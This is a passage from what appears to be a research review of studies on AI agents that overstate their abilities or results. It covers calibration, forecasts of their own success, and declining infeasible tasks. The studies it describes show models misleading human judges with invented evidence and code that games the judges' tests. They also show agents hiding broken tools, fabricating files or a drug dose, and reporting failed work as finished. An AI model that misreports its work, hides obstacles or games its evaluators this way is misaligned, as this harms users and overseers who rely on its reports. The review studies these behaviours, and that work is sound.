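| Calibrated reward calculation | 77% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.58 |

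The implied confidence is the accuracy plus the calibration error. It equals the model's average stated confidence if the model was overconfident at every level, and is otherwise an upper limit on that average. When the reward model could score the confidence statements, training pushed them almost to the maximum, and they no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is the clearest sign in the three experiments that training on approval can lead a model to overstate its claims when overstatement is not penalized.

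The last two rows are corrections that Leng and colleagues designed. Calibrated reward modelling retrains the reward model on copies of each reply with high and low confidence scores. The reward model learns to favour high confidence on the reply that judges chose and low confidence on the one they rejected. Calibrated reward calculation leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores the answer without it, and then adjusts the reward:

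reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the recent average, full confidence adds a point to its reward and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below, full confidence subtracts a point and zero confidence adds one, so the model gets more reward by saying that it is unsure.

Both corrections reduced the calibration error without much loss of accuracy or conversational quality. On the common-sense questions, though, discrimination was no better than before preference training. The model's average confidence became more realistic, but its confidence in a particular answer still gave little indication of whether that answer was correct.

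Both corrections also rely on the reward model's scores to identify good answers, which works when human approval matches quality. If judges approve a database move because it looks complete, either correction would reward the agent for being confident about it, even if the payment records are missing.

### Approval without better work

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge work that models produced before and after preference training. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 judges had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests. Judges earned more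 for correct decisions.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. The table shows the change in approval, in percentage points, and the share of wrong outputs that judges approved.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
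|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The rate of false approvals rose by about 24 percentage points on questions and 18 on programming. Judges were as diligent as before training. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

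The trained question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, selective quotations and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the judges' own tests. In one case its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The original model usually failed the first test the judge wrote.

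Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on true correctness. These models did get better at the tasks, and they misled judges far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

No human judged the programs during training in the programming experiment. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They had seen that judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 correlation between one judge and another. The tests therefore approximated a hurried judge fairly well, but the result is equally good evidence about the danger of weak automatic tests.

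The situation in these experiments is the closest to a completion claim, since the model presents its work as correct and someone has to check it. The experiments also show that training can lower the share of wrong answers that judges catch, which fell from 53% to 30% after the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Judges who catch enough false completion claims at the start of training may catch too few by the end.

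A model may have fewer ways to mislead when it makes a promise before starting the work, because many of the tricks that Wen and colleagues found involved manipulating evidence. Their experiments used models with about seven billion parameters, which were small even in 2024, and more capable models might respond differently to the same reward.

### Evidence from newer models

Few studies have directly repeated these experiments on models from 2025 or 2026. Fein and colleagues' study is the closest, but it tested only reward models and did not use them to train other models. Other recent work measures related behaviour or uses comparisons based on correctness instead of approval.

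*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models gave no hedge in 75.3% of their wrong answers. They hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but the hedges were a poor guide to accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.56. When models answered questions that left out information needed to identify their subject, only 5.7% of the answers first mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. An agent that overlooks a missing encryption key would make a similar mistake. The study does not trace the unhedged errors to preference training.

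Two other studies measured the effect of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards. The preferred answers in the training data were the correct ones, so a human preference for confident answers could not have caused the drop. The researchers suggest that learning to prefer some outputs over others may itself raise a model's confidence.

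*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reached a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a model from 2025. The model was well calibrated after it was trained to imitate correct answers, but DPO and reinforcement learning on the same tasks made its calibration worse. Correctness again determined which answers to prefer. For mathematics and trivia questions, the rejected reply in every DPO pair was blank. The model learned to prefer a correct answer to no answer, but it saw no example in which admitting ignorance was preferred to a wrong answer.

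These results make it harder to blame judges for a model's overconfidence. Even if developers removed any preference for confidence from their data, the training method or the way they construct preference pairs could still make the model overconfident.

There is also evidence that preference training can improve the calibration of stated confidence. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), describes a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues that compared the probability a model gives to the tokens in its answer with the confidence it states as a number. After preference training, the token probabilities were less well calibrated but the stated numbers were better calibrated.

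This may be consistent with Leng and colleagues' findings. Their ordinary training also reduced the error in Llama3-8B's stated confidence on most tests, and the error rose mainly when the reward model could score confidence statements. The two studies suggest that the effect depends on whether confidence statements appear in the training and how they are rewarded.

Stated confidence is a more relevant measure than token probability for feasibility claims, because it is what the user reads. A high token probability only means that the model is very likely to write those words. A model might assign a probability of 99% to the sentence "I don't have the key I need for this task."

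### Other causes of overclaiming

An agent may also attempt jobs it should decline because its tests give no credit for declining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, so it beats abstaining when:

*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, a model scores best by answering only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the penalty is 4, it needs an 80% chance. Ordinary training on automatic checks sets the penalty at zero, so the model scores best by always guessing.

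This is a strong explanation for why agents rarely decline, and it holds even if nobody likes confident language. It explains less about what an agent says when it attempts a task, because such tests score the result and not the promise. False promises would need a further explanation, such as approval for the promise itself or a general habit of sounding certain.

Automatic checks might create that habit. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They asked each version 22,267 factual questions and counted an answer as near-certain if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

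| Latest stage of training | Near-certain wrong answers | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training on text | 63 | 4% |
| Instruction tuning | 258 | 8% |
| Preference training | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on automatic checks | 852 | 13% |

Preference training added 363 near-certain errors, more than instruction tuning (195) or automatic checks (231) but slightly less than half the total increase. The count is based on token probabilities, so it doesn't show how often the model would have claimed to be certain. The stages were also tested in only one order, and each may have strengthened habits formed in the one before.

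Models may also copy confident language from the text they learn from. Ulmer and colleagues found that expressions of certainty varied widely across several kinds of writing. Newspaper articles, for example, mention 100% exceptionally often because they quote people who say they are completely sure. In three of four instruction-tuning datasets, expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it. Expressions that were common in the texts also tended to be common in the answers of six commercial models, although the researchers could not tell whether those models had trained on the same texts.

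Zhou and colleagues compared three related versions of GPT-3 and found that only the one with preference training used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The original and instruction-tuned versions used more hedges. If text were the main cause of overconfidence, those two versions should have sounded overconfident as well. This is evidence against text as the whole explanation, but it comes from one old family of models. Zhou and colleagues found the same reversal in LLaMA-2, but there they could compare the original models only with versions that had been through both instruction tuning and preference training, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two stages.

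Ulmer and colleagues gave commercial models different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation, and asked the same trivia questions in each. How the models expressed uncertainty, and how well it matched their accuracy, changed markedly with the role. An agent's instructions might therefore encourage overclaiming without any further training. A developer who tells an agent to reassure customers could get more full promises from a model that would otherwise have mentioned the key.

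### Isolating the effect on feasibility claims

To find out how much preference training contributes to overclaiming, researchers could train four copies of one instruction-tuned model on the same jobs, varying only the source of the reward. Some of the jobs would be infeasible, like the database move without the key.

| Copy | Source of the reward | What a rise in overclaiming would suggest |
|---|---|---|
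| Promise only | Judges compare replies before any work exists | Approval without a visible outcome may be the cause |
| Outcome shown | The same judges compare the same replies and learn how each job ended | Judges reward promises even when they can see them fail |
| Automatic check | A test rewards finished jobs and ignores what the agent said | Rewarding success alone is enough |
| Matched claims | Judges compare replies that make the same claim but differ in other ways | The training method makes claims bolder by itself |

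If the argument from preference training is right, overclaiming will rise most in the promise-only copy. If it rose just as much in the copy with matched claims, the judges' preference for promises would not be the main cause. The copies would all start from the same model, so text from earlier training couldn't explain a difference between them. They would also need the same amount of training and the same drift penalty.

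Researchers would then give each copy new jobs and compare its promises with its own success rate over repeated attempts, because a copy that had become better at moving databases would be right to promise more. Including feasible jobs would show whether training had specifically increased false promises or had made the agent more willing to promise success on any job.

The test should also measure the agent's estimate of success separately from what it promises users. Researchers could ask each copy for a probability of success in a separate conversation and never reward the answer. If a copy gave the database move a 5% chance there but promised the employee that it would finish the whole job, training would have changed what it tells users more than what it predicts.

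## How well agents forecast their own success

An agent that promises to finish a task may simply expect to succeed. If models overestimate their chances even when nobody is choosing between their replies, some overclaiming would happen without any reward for promises. Researchers have tested this by asking models to estimate their probability of success and comparing the estimates with the results. The models are usually overconfident, sometimes by more than 50 percentage points, and their forecasts are often about the same for tasks they fail as for tasks they finish.

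### Forecasts before any work

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues reported three experiments with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. In the first, each model read 1,140 short Python programming tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. It then attempted the tasks separately. The researchers had warned the models that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", but every model still predicted more successes than it achieved.

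Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve and became less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, because a model that can think before replying might solve the task first and then report on it. The forecasts therefore came from models without the reasoning that agents normally have.

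### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, each model acted as a contractor and received nine offers of programming work, one after another. It earned $1 for a correct program, lost $1 for a faulty one, and earned nothing if it declined. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer. After each contract it accepted, the model learned the result before seeing the next offer.

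A contract with a chance *p* of success earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so a model maximizing average profit would accept whenever its forecast was above 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its forecast was above a cut-off and declined them when it was below. The decisions were therefore roughly rational given the forecasts, and the models made poor choices mainly because their forecasts were too high. But each model wrote its forecast and its decision in the same reply, which may have made the two more consistent.

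The cut-offs also showed that the models were averse to risk. If a model with no profit so far accepts only contracts that it thinks have at least an 80% chance of success, then at exactly 80% it is indifferent between accepting and declining. An 80% chance of gaining a dollar then balances a 20% chance of losing one, so the model gives a loss four times the weight of an equal gain.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more offers, and their profits rose sharply. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half the offers, which is the ideal share. Its average forecast fell much less than its acceptance rate, and it got no better at telling which tasks it would complete and which it would fail. Because the model was so averse to risk, a modest drop in its forecasts pushed many offers below its cut-off. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or decisions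 and made roughly zero profit. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and no model fully corrected its overconfidence.

Barkan and colleagues helped the models by telling them to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. The employee with the database gives no such instructions.

### What recalibration can fix

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could raise its profits without getting better at telling which contracts it could complete, because it already had some ability to do this that it wasn't using. Suppose two agents each receive ten contracts on the same terms, and each can complete five.

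| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the five jobs it can do | 90% for four, 70% for one | 80% for all |
| Forecasts for the five jobs it can't do | 90% for one, 70% for four | 80% for all |
| Overconfidence | 30 points | 30 points |
| AUROC | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Profit if it accepts every job above 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Profit after lowering every forecast by 30 points | $3 | $0 |

At first, both agents accept all ten jobs and break even. After its forecasts are lowered, agent A accepts only the five jobs it had given a 90% chance of success, completing four and failing one. Agent B now gives every job a 50% chance, which is right on average but doesn't help it choose between them.

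A developer with records of past jobs can recalibrate an agent's forecasts without retraining it. Making the agent better at telling which jobs it will finish requires new information or training that rewards accurate forecasts. After recalibration, an agent like A might warn the employee about the database job and promise to finish an easier one without a warning, while an agent like B would give the same warning for both.

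### Forecasts during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 software repairs, with up to 70 tool calls per repair, and asked them to forecast their success again after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on repairs they would complete, which at first made them better at distinguishing successes from failures. But their confidence also rose, more slowly, on repairs they would fail, and they ended up worse at making this distinction than at the start. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others.

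In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues published a similar study of 100 harder programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro test. The average solution changed 107 lines of code across about four files. The forecaster was a separate copy of the model doing the work, and it could read files but not run the tests. Before the work, it was given only the task and the existing code. During the work it was given the steps so far, and afterwards the finished patch (the proposed changes to the code). The table shows the average forecasts.

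| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The agents' forecasts of success fell during the work by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that an agent has noticed trouble, and little help in deciding which tasks to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 had become too pessimistic three-quarters of the way through, but another copy of it that saw the finished patch was again far too optimistic.

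Seeing the patch didn't clearly help the forecasters tell good work from bad. AUROC fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a forecaster gave a browser task a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on the exact name of a setting that it couldn't look up. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a patch that seemed sensible, but the patch failed.

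However, the differences between these AUROCs could easily be due to chance, since Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on only 22 tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts made before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. Kaddour and colleagues state that forecasts made before the work discriminate better, but omit this caveat, in the abstract listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence about which forecasts discriminate best.

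In long web searches, by contrast, *Last Step Matters* (August 2026) found that confidence was a weak guide to success early on and a much better one near the end. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. Confidence may become more reliable late in a search because the agent can find a document that plainly answers the question, whereas a patch can look much the same whether or not it works.

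### Asking the forecaster to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also told forecasters to look for bugs in the patch before estimating its chance of success, which lowered the average forecast by 12 to 15 percentage points. In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return a new identifier, and its short patch failed. A forecaster without the instruction had given the patch an 85% chance. A forecaster told to look for bugs gave it 25%, after noticing that the code producing the output would still leave the identifier out.

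The instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts almost equally for successful patches (11 points) and failed ones (12 points). A standard statistical correction of the ordinary forecasts did far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But the ordinary forecasts barely separated good patches from bad ones, so the corrected forecasts were probably close to the overall success rate of 35% for most patches, as agent B's would be.

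Looking may have helped the other two models tell successful patches from failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its forecasts by 5 points on successful patches and 18 on failed ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its forecasts by 8 and 16. Their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, though again the sample is too small to rule out chance.

Getting a second opinion from another company's model did little to guard against wrong forecasts. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs in finished patches, they agreed less often (44%), and their shared predictions were right more often (38%).

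### Results from the second half of 2026

No published study seems to have measured how well the leading models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, forecast their own success. The closest measurements cover their predecessors and smaller relatives.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared two small models with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights. Each model estimated its chance of completing tasks that involved typing commands into a computer. Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training for such work. These are the results on the easier of two sets of tasks, with the average forecast calculated from the other two figures.

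| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% | 38 points |
| Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% | 22 points |
| GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% | 13 points |

The success rates differed by 31 percentage points, but the forecasts differed by only 9. The stronger models were less overconfident mainly because they succeeded more often, rather than because they made lower forecasts. In one task involving login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

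A model that always forecasts 85% will seem badly overconfident when it succeeds 40% of the time and almost perfectly calibrated when it succeeds 80% of the time. A similar effect may explain why Claude Opus 4.5's calibration error was 0.14 on *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test published in July, but 0.37 when it reviewed patches in Kaddour and colleagues' study. It was right 75% of the time on *ConfidenceBench* and 27% of the time on the patches. A newer agent's smaller gap between forecast and success on a familiar test therefore doesn't show that its forecasts will be realistic on harder tasks.

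Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, tested eight models in November, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 household tasks in a simulator. Before starting, the models generally expected near-complete success. They lowered their expectations as they worked but still overestimated the result at the end. One agent that had to eat bread ate an aubergine instead and reported progress with 96% confidence. Some failures followed unforeseeable disturbances that the researchers had added, such as making the agent drop an object.

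A simple recalibration reduced the calibration error of all eight models. Their predictions before starting work also separated successes from failures much better than those in Kaddour and colleagues' study, with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87. But the tasks ranged from simple gestures to chores with several stages, so a model could do well just by recognising which kinds of task are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an October study of small Qwen models, tested this ability separately from the ability to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. In the first steps of a job, the models' confidence distinguished easier tasks from harder ones with an AUROC of about 0.83. Across repeated attempts by the same model at the same task, early confidence distinguished successes from failures much less well, with AUROCs from 0.46 to 0.68 depending on the model and the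 set of tasks. The employee handing over the database mainly needs to know whether the task is hard for the agent, while someone deciding whether to stop an agent partway through needs to know whether that attempt is likely to fail.

Agents' forecasts can also be too pessimistic. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents in October how long 222 tasks would take them. GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated its time on 83% of tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 66% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 63%. The researchers timed when each agent stopped, not when it had a correct result, so these figures don't show that an agent's promise to finish by a given time would be safe to rely on.

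In smaller preliminary studies, agents rebuilt computer programs and then scored their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. Some models were also underconfident in MarketBench, a test in which agents bid for jobs. In a November study, *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored its own projects 7 points lower than other models scored them, partly because it scores everyone's work strictly.

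Agents' reports can be very accurate when their work is easy to check. *AutoformBench* (November 2026) compared agents' final reports with independent grading on mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, were right in 2,959 of 2,969 reports. All ten errors were false claims of success. The agents made these reports after working on the proofs, so the results don't show whether they could have predicted which ones they would finish.

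### From a forecast to a promise

These results support the first premise, that agents can overstate what they can do. They don't show that preference training causes the error, because neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues compared the same model before and after that training. And a model as overconfident as Gemini 3 Pro was before starting work may rarely offer to do only part of a job, so judges would seldom get to choose between a partial offer and a full one.

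A probability given to a researcher is also different from a claim made to win approval. In the software repair experiment, Barkan and colleagues told the models that they were being judged on the accuracy of their forecasts, not on their repairs. A user deciding whether to give an agent a job may reward a different answer.

An agent that forecasts its success poorly may still have the information for a better forecast. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (July 2026) reported that simple statistical tools could use a coding agent's internal activity to predict, well above chance, whether its current program was correct. They could also predict the results of some edits up to about 25 steps ahead.

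An agent may carry on with a task even after stating the problem. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 tasks that could not be completed properly because of an obstacle. It identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks but stopped and gave the right reason in only 26.

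## Whether agents decline, stop or admit failure on tasks they cannot do

Agents often carry on with tasks they can't complete, and some then report success. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 can do this even after identifying the obstacle, so failing to notice it can't be the only cause. An agent may also notice the obstacle and try anyway, notice it and hide it, or follow an instruction to keep going.

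| Cause | In the database example | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The agent never checks whether it can open the payment records | Its log and reasoning never mention the missing key |
| Trying anyway | It finds that it lacks the key and looks for another way in | It mentions the key, keeps working and reports the result truthfully |
| Hiding the obstacle | It finds that it lacks the key and reports that everything has moved | Its log contains the access error but its report doesn't |
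| Following an instruction | The employee has told it not to come back with problems | It behaves differently without the instruction |

Preference training would most directly encourage an agent to hide what kept it from finishing a task, because a judge who reads only the agent's report is likely to prefer a report of success to an explanation of failure. Even without such a judge, automatic checks that give no credit for declining would be enough to encourage an agent to attempt a task it cannot do.

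### Removing a tool that the task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built a set of infeasible tasks with a method they call FeasiGen. They took tasks from four existing tests of tool use, had three leading models attempt them, and recorded which tools each successful run used. If every successful run of a task used the same tool, such as a payment tool, the task probably can't be done without it, so they removed that tool. This gave them 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked 283 of these and confirmed that 94.7% were infeasible. In about half of the exceptions, another tool could do the same job, such as a search engine in place of the removed dictionary.

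Each model had instructions to check whether the available tools were sufficient before starting. If they weren't, the model was to reply "STOP", name what was missing, and not fall back on its own knowledge. The nine models still continued with between 23.5% (GPT-5.5) and 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the infeasible tasks, averaged over the four sources. They might continue more often without such instructions.

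Models that did well on the original tasks didn't always decline the infeasible ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest success rate on the original tasks (59.6%) but continued on 54.6% of the infeasible ones. GPT-5.5 was the best at stopping, though it succeeded on only 51.1% of the original tasks.

Cheng and colleagues counted a reply as stopping if it contained the signal or said that a necessary tool was missing. They counted all other replies as continuing, including partial answers and suggestions of outside services the user could try, so an agent that continued did not necessarily overclaim.

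The paper also lists how many infeasible tasks each model completed correctly, but these figures most likely count the tasks on which the model continued. The two numbers are equal for every model and every source of tasks. That would mean no model ever failed a task after continuing, yet the paper also reports how many tokens models spent continuing until they failed. If the figures do count continuations, they are not evidence for the paper's suggestion that models may have memorised the answers.

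Models stopped much more often when one model planned the work and another carried it out. The planner had to list what the task required before either model used a tool.

| Model | Continued when working alone | Continued when it was the planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6% to 17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8% to 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6% to 4.1% |

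The ranges cover different partners, and changing the partner made much less difference than changing the planner. This suggests that many single agents continued because they had never compared the task with their tools. However, Cheng and colleagues ran the pairs only on infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped at every task, feasible or not, would have scored perfectly.

### Questions without an answer

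*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether 20 models abstain when they can't answer a question, using 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields that such training emphasises.

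Cheng and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this. They tested three Qwen3.5 models with reasoning on and off, and reasoning lowered the continuation rate by 14.6 percentage points for two of them. The largest model continued slightly more often with reasoning (44.7% compared with 40.0%), partly because it suggested alternatives when it should have stopped. But switching reasoning on is different from training a model to reason. A model may learn in training to answer whenever it can, and still use reasoning to check for missing tools when instructed to.

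Newer models don't always abstain more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a test of factual questions without web access. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its score, right answers minus wrong answers, was about the same.

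### Hiding broken tools and missing files

A refusal is easy to recognise, but an agent that has quietly worked around a problem may hand over something that looks complete. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with an ordinary fault, such as a file that wouldn't open. Nothing in the tasks encouraged the agents to lie. GPT-5 judged whether each reply disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or made up a file still counted as honest if it gave any hint of having done so.

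| What went wrong | Average share of runs that hid it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% to 97.5% |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% to 90% |
| The file wouldn't open, but a similar one nearby would | 53.6% | 2.5% to 90% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72% | 30% to 97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | 60.7% | 0% to 82.5% |

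The third row gives the share of runs in which the agent answered from the wrong file without saying so. When the file didn't exist, agents made one up and saved it under the requested name in 45% of runs.

In some logs, the agent had the relevant information. In one, it searched for a drug dose, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is good evidence that agents sometimes hide an obstacle after noticing it, but it doesn't show how often, because Guo and colleagues chose ten runs to illustrate the behaviour. In other runs, the agent may have treated an error message as a minor glitch and lost track of it.

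Guo and colleagues also changed the instructions for three of the models. Many tasks had required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which leaves little room to report a problem. When they removed that requirement, the share of runs in which the agent hid the problem fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate test, telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual lowered the share from 64–83% to 25–50%. The wording of the request therefore accounts for a large part of the behaviour, though agents still hid problems in many runs when told to report them.

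GPT-5 never hid the fact that a file didn't exist, but it did not mention the missing download tool in 72.5% of runs. OpenAI had built measures against deception into the model. If those measures explain the result for missing files, they did not carry over to the missing tool, a very similar obstacle.

### Reporting failed work as finished

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that any reported success on an impossible task must come from an unintended shortcut. On feasible tasks, researchers have to check the result separately. Advani (2026) did this in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, comparing agents' closing messages with the state of the company's database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it had issued a refund when none existed.

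The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. They claimed success in 36% of those and admitted the problem or transferred the customer in 44%, while the rest were unclear. The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model tended to explain in its reasoning why an action should have worked without checking whether it had, so its false reports seem closer to undetected errors than to deliberate concealment.

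The agents succeeded in 82% of conversations, so if they reported all those successes, only about 7% of their success reports were false. An agent that rarely fails misleads few customers even if it hides a third of its failures. If it hid the same share on tasks like the database move, where failure is more likely, many more of its success reports would be false.

False claims made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change things. An agent may be less likely to claim falsely that a phone works when the customer can check it. But telecom is a single domain and differs from the others in many ways, so Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

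Advani also asked five AI models to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks. The judges were poor at telling false successes from real ones, with an AUROC no higher than 0.64. When they compared a failed run that claimed success with one that admitted failure, they rated the false claim as more complete 70% to 82% of the time, depending on the judge and the instructions. A developer who used such a judge to reward agents would reward overclaiming more than admitting failure, even if people had no preference for confident reports.

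Agents that fail a task sometimes neither admit it nor claim success. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled a robot by writing code and had to state whether they had succeeded. Each of the three set-ups had 75 attempts. Agents in the most successful set-up failed 20 times, admitted 14 of those failures and claimed success in three. Agents in the other two failed 38 and 41 times, admitted only 14 and 12 of those failures, and claimed success in 13 and 11. In the rest, they did not say whether they had succeeded. Treating every unadmitted failure as an overclaim would therefore make overclaiming seem more common than it was.

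### Reports from real coding work

Simulated tasks may contain more traps than ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had written for real software developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A report could count because it gave the wrong number of files or stated a guess about the cause of a bug as a fact, so the figure is not the share of jobs that failed.

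To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, the researchers studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. The sample over-represents mistakes that users can discover, such as saying a program is fixed when it still crashes.

The agents had usually done real work. One repaired a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the real program, and told the user that the plugin should now start normally. It hung as soon as the user tried it. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the previous version, which was still running. Both agents had evidence that something worked, but it wasn't evidence for what they told the user, so a log with no errors doesn't rule out an overclaim.

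### Whether newer models overclaim less

Most published comparisons between generations cover Anthropic's models, and these suggest that newer models overclaim less. The figures below come from the September system card and two summaries of earlier cards, Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) and *Section 4a*.

| Behaviour measured | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicts the work, share of training episodes | Opus 4.6: 0.59%; Sonnet 4.6: 0.46% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
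| Dishonest summaries of coding work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |

The two figures for Sonnet 4.6 differ by a factor of about 140. One covers all kinds of training episodes and counts only clear-cut contradictions, while the other comes from a test aimed at dishonest summaries. Neither shows how often the model overclaims in normal use. Comparing figures from different companies is of little use unless they come from the same test, but the direction within each row is more informative.

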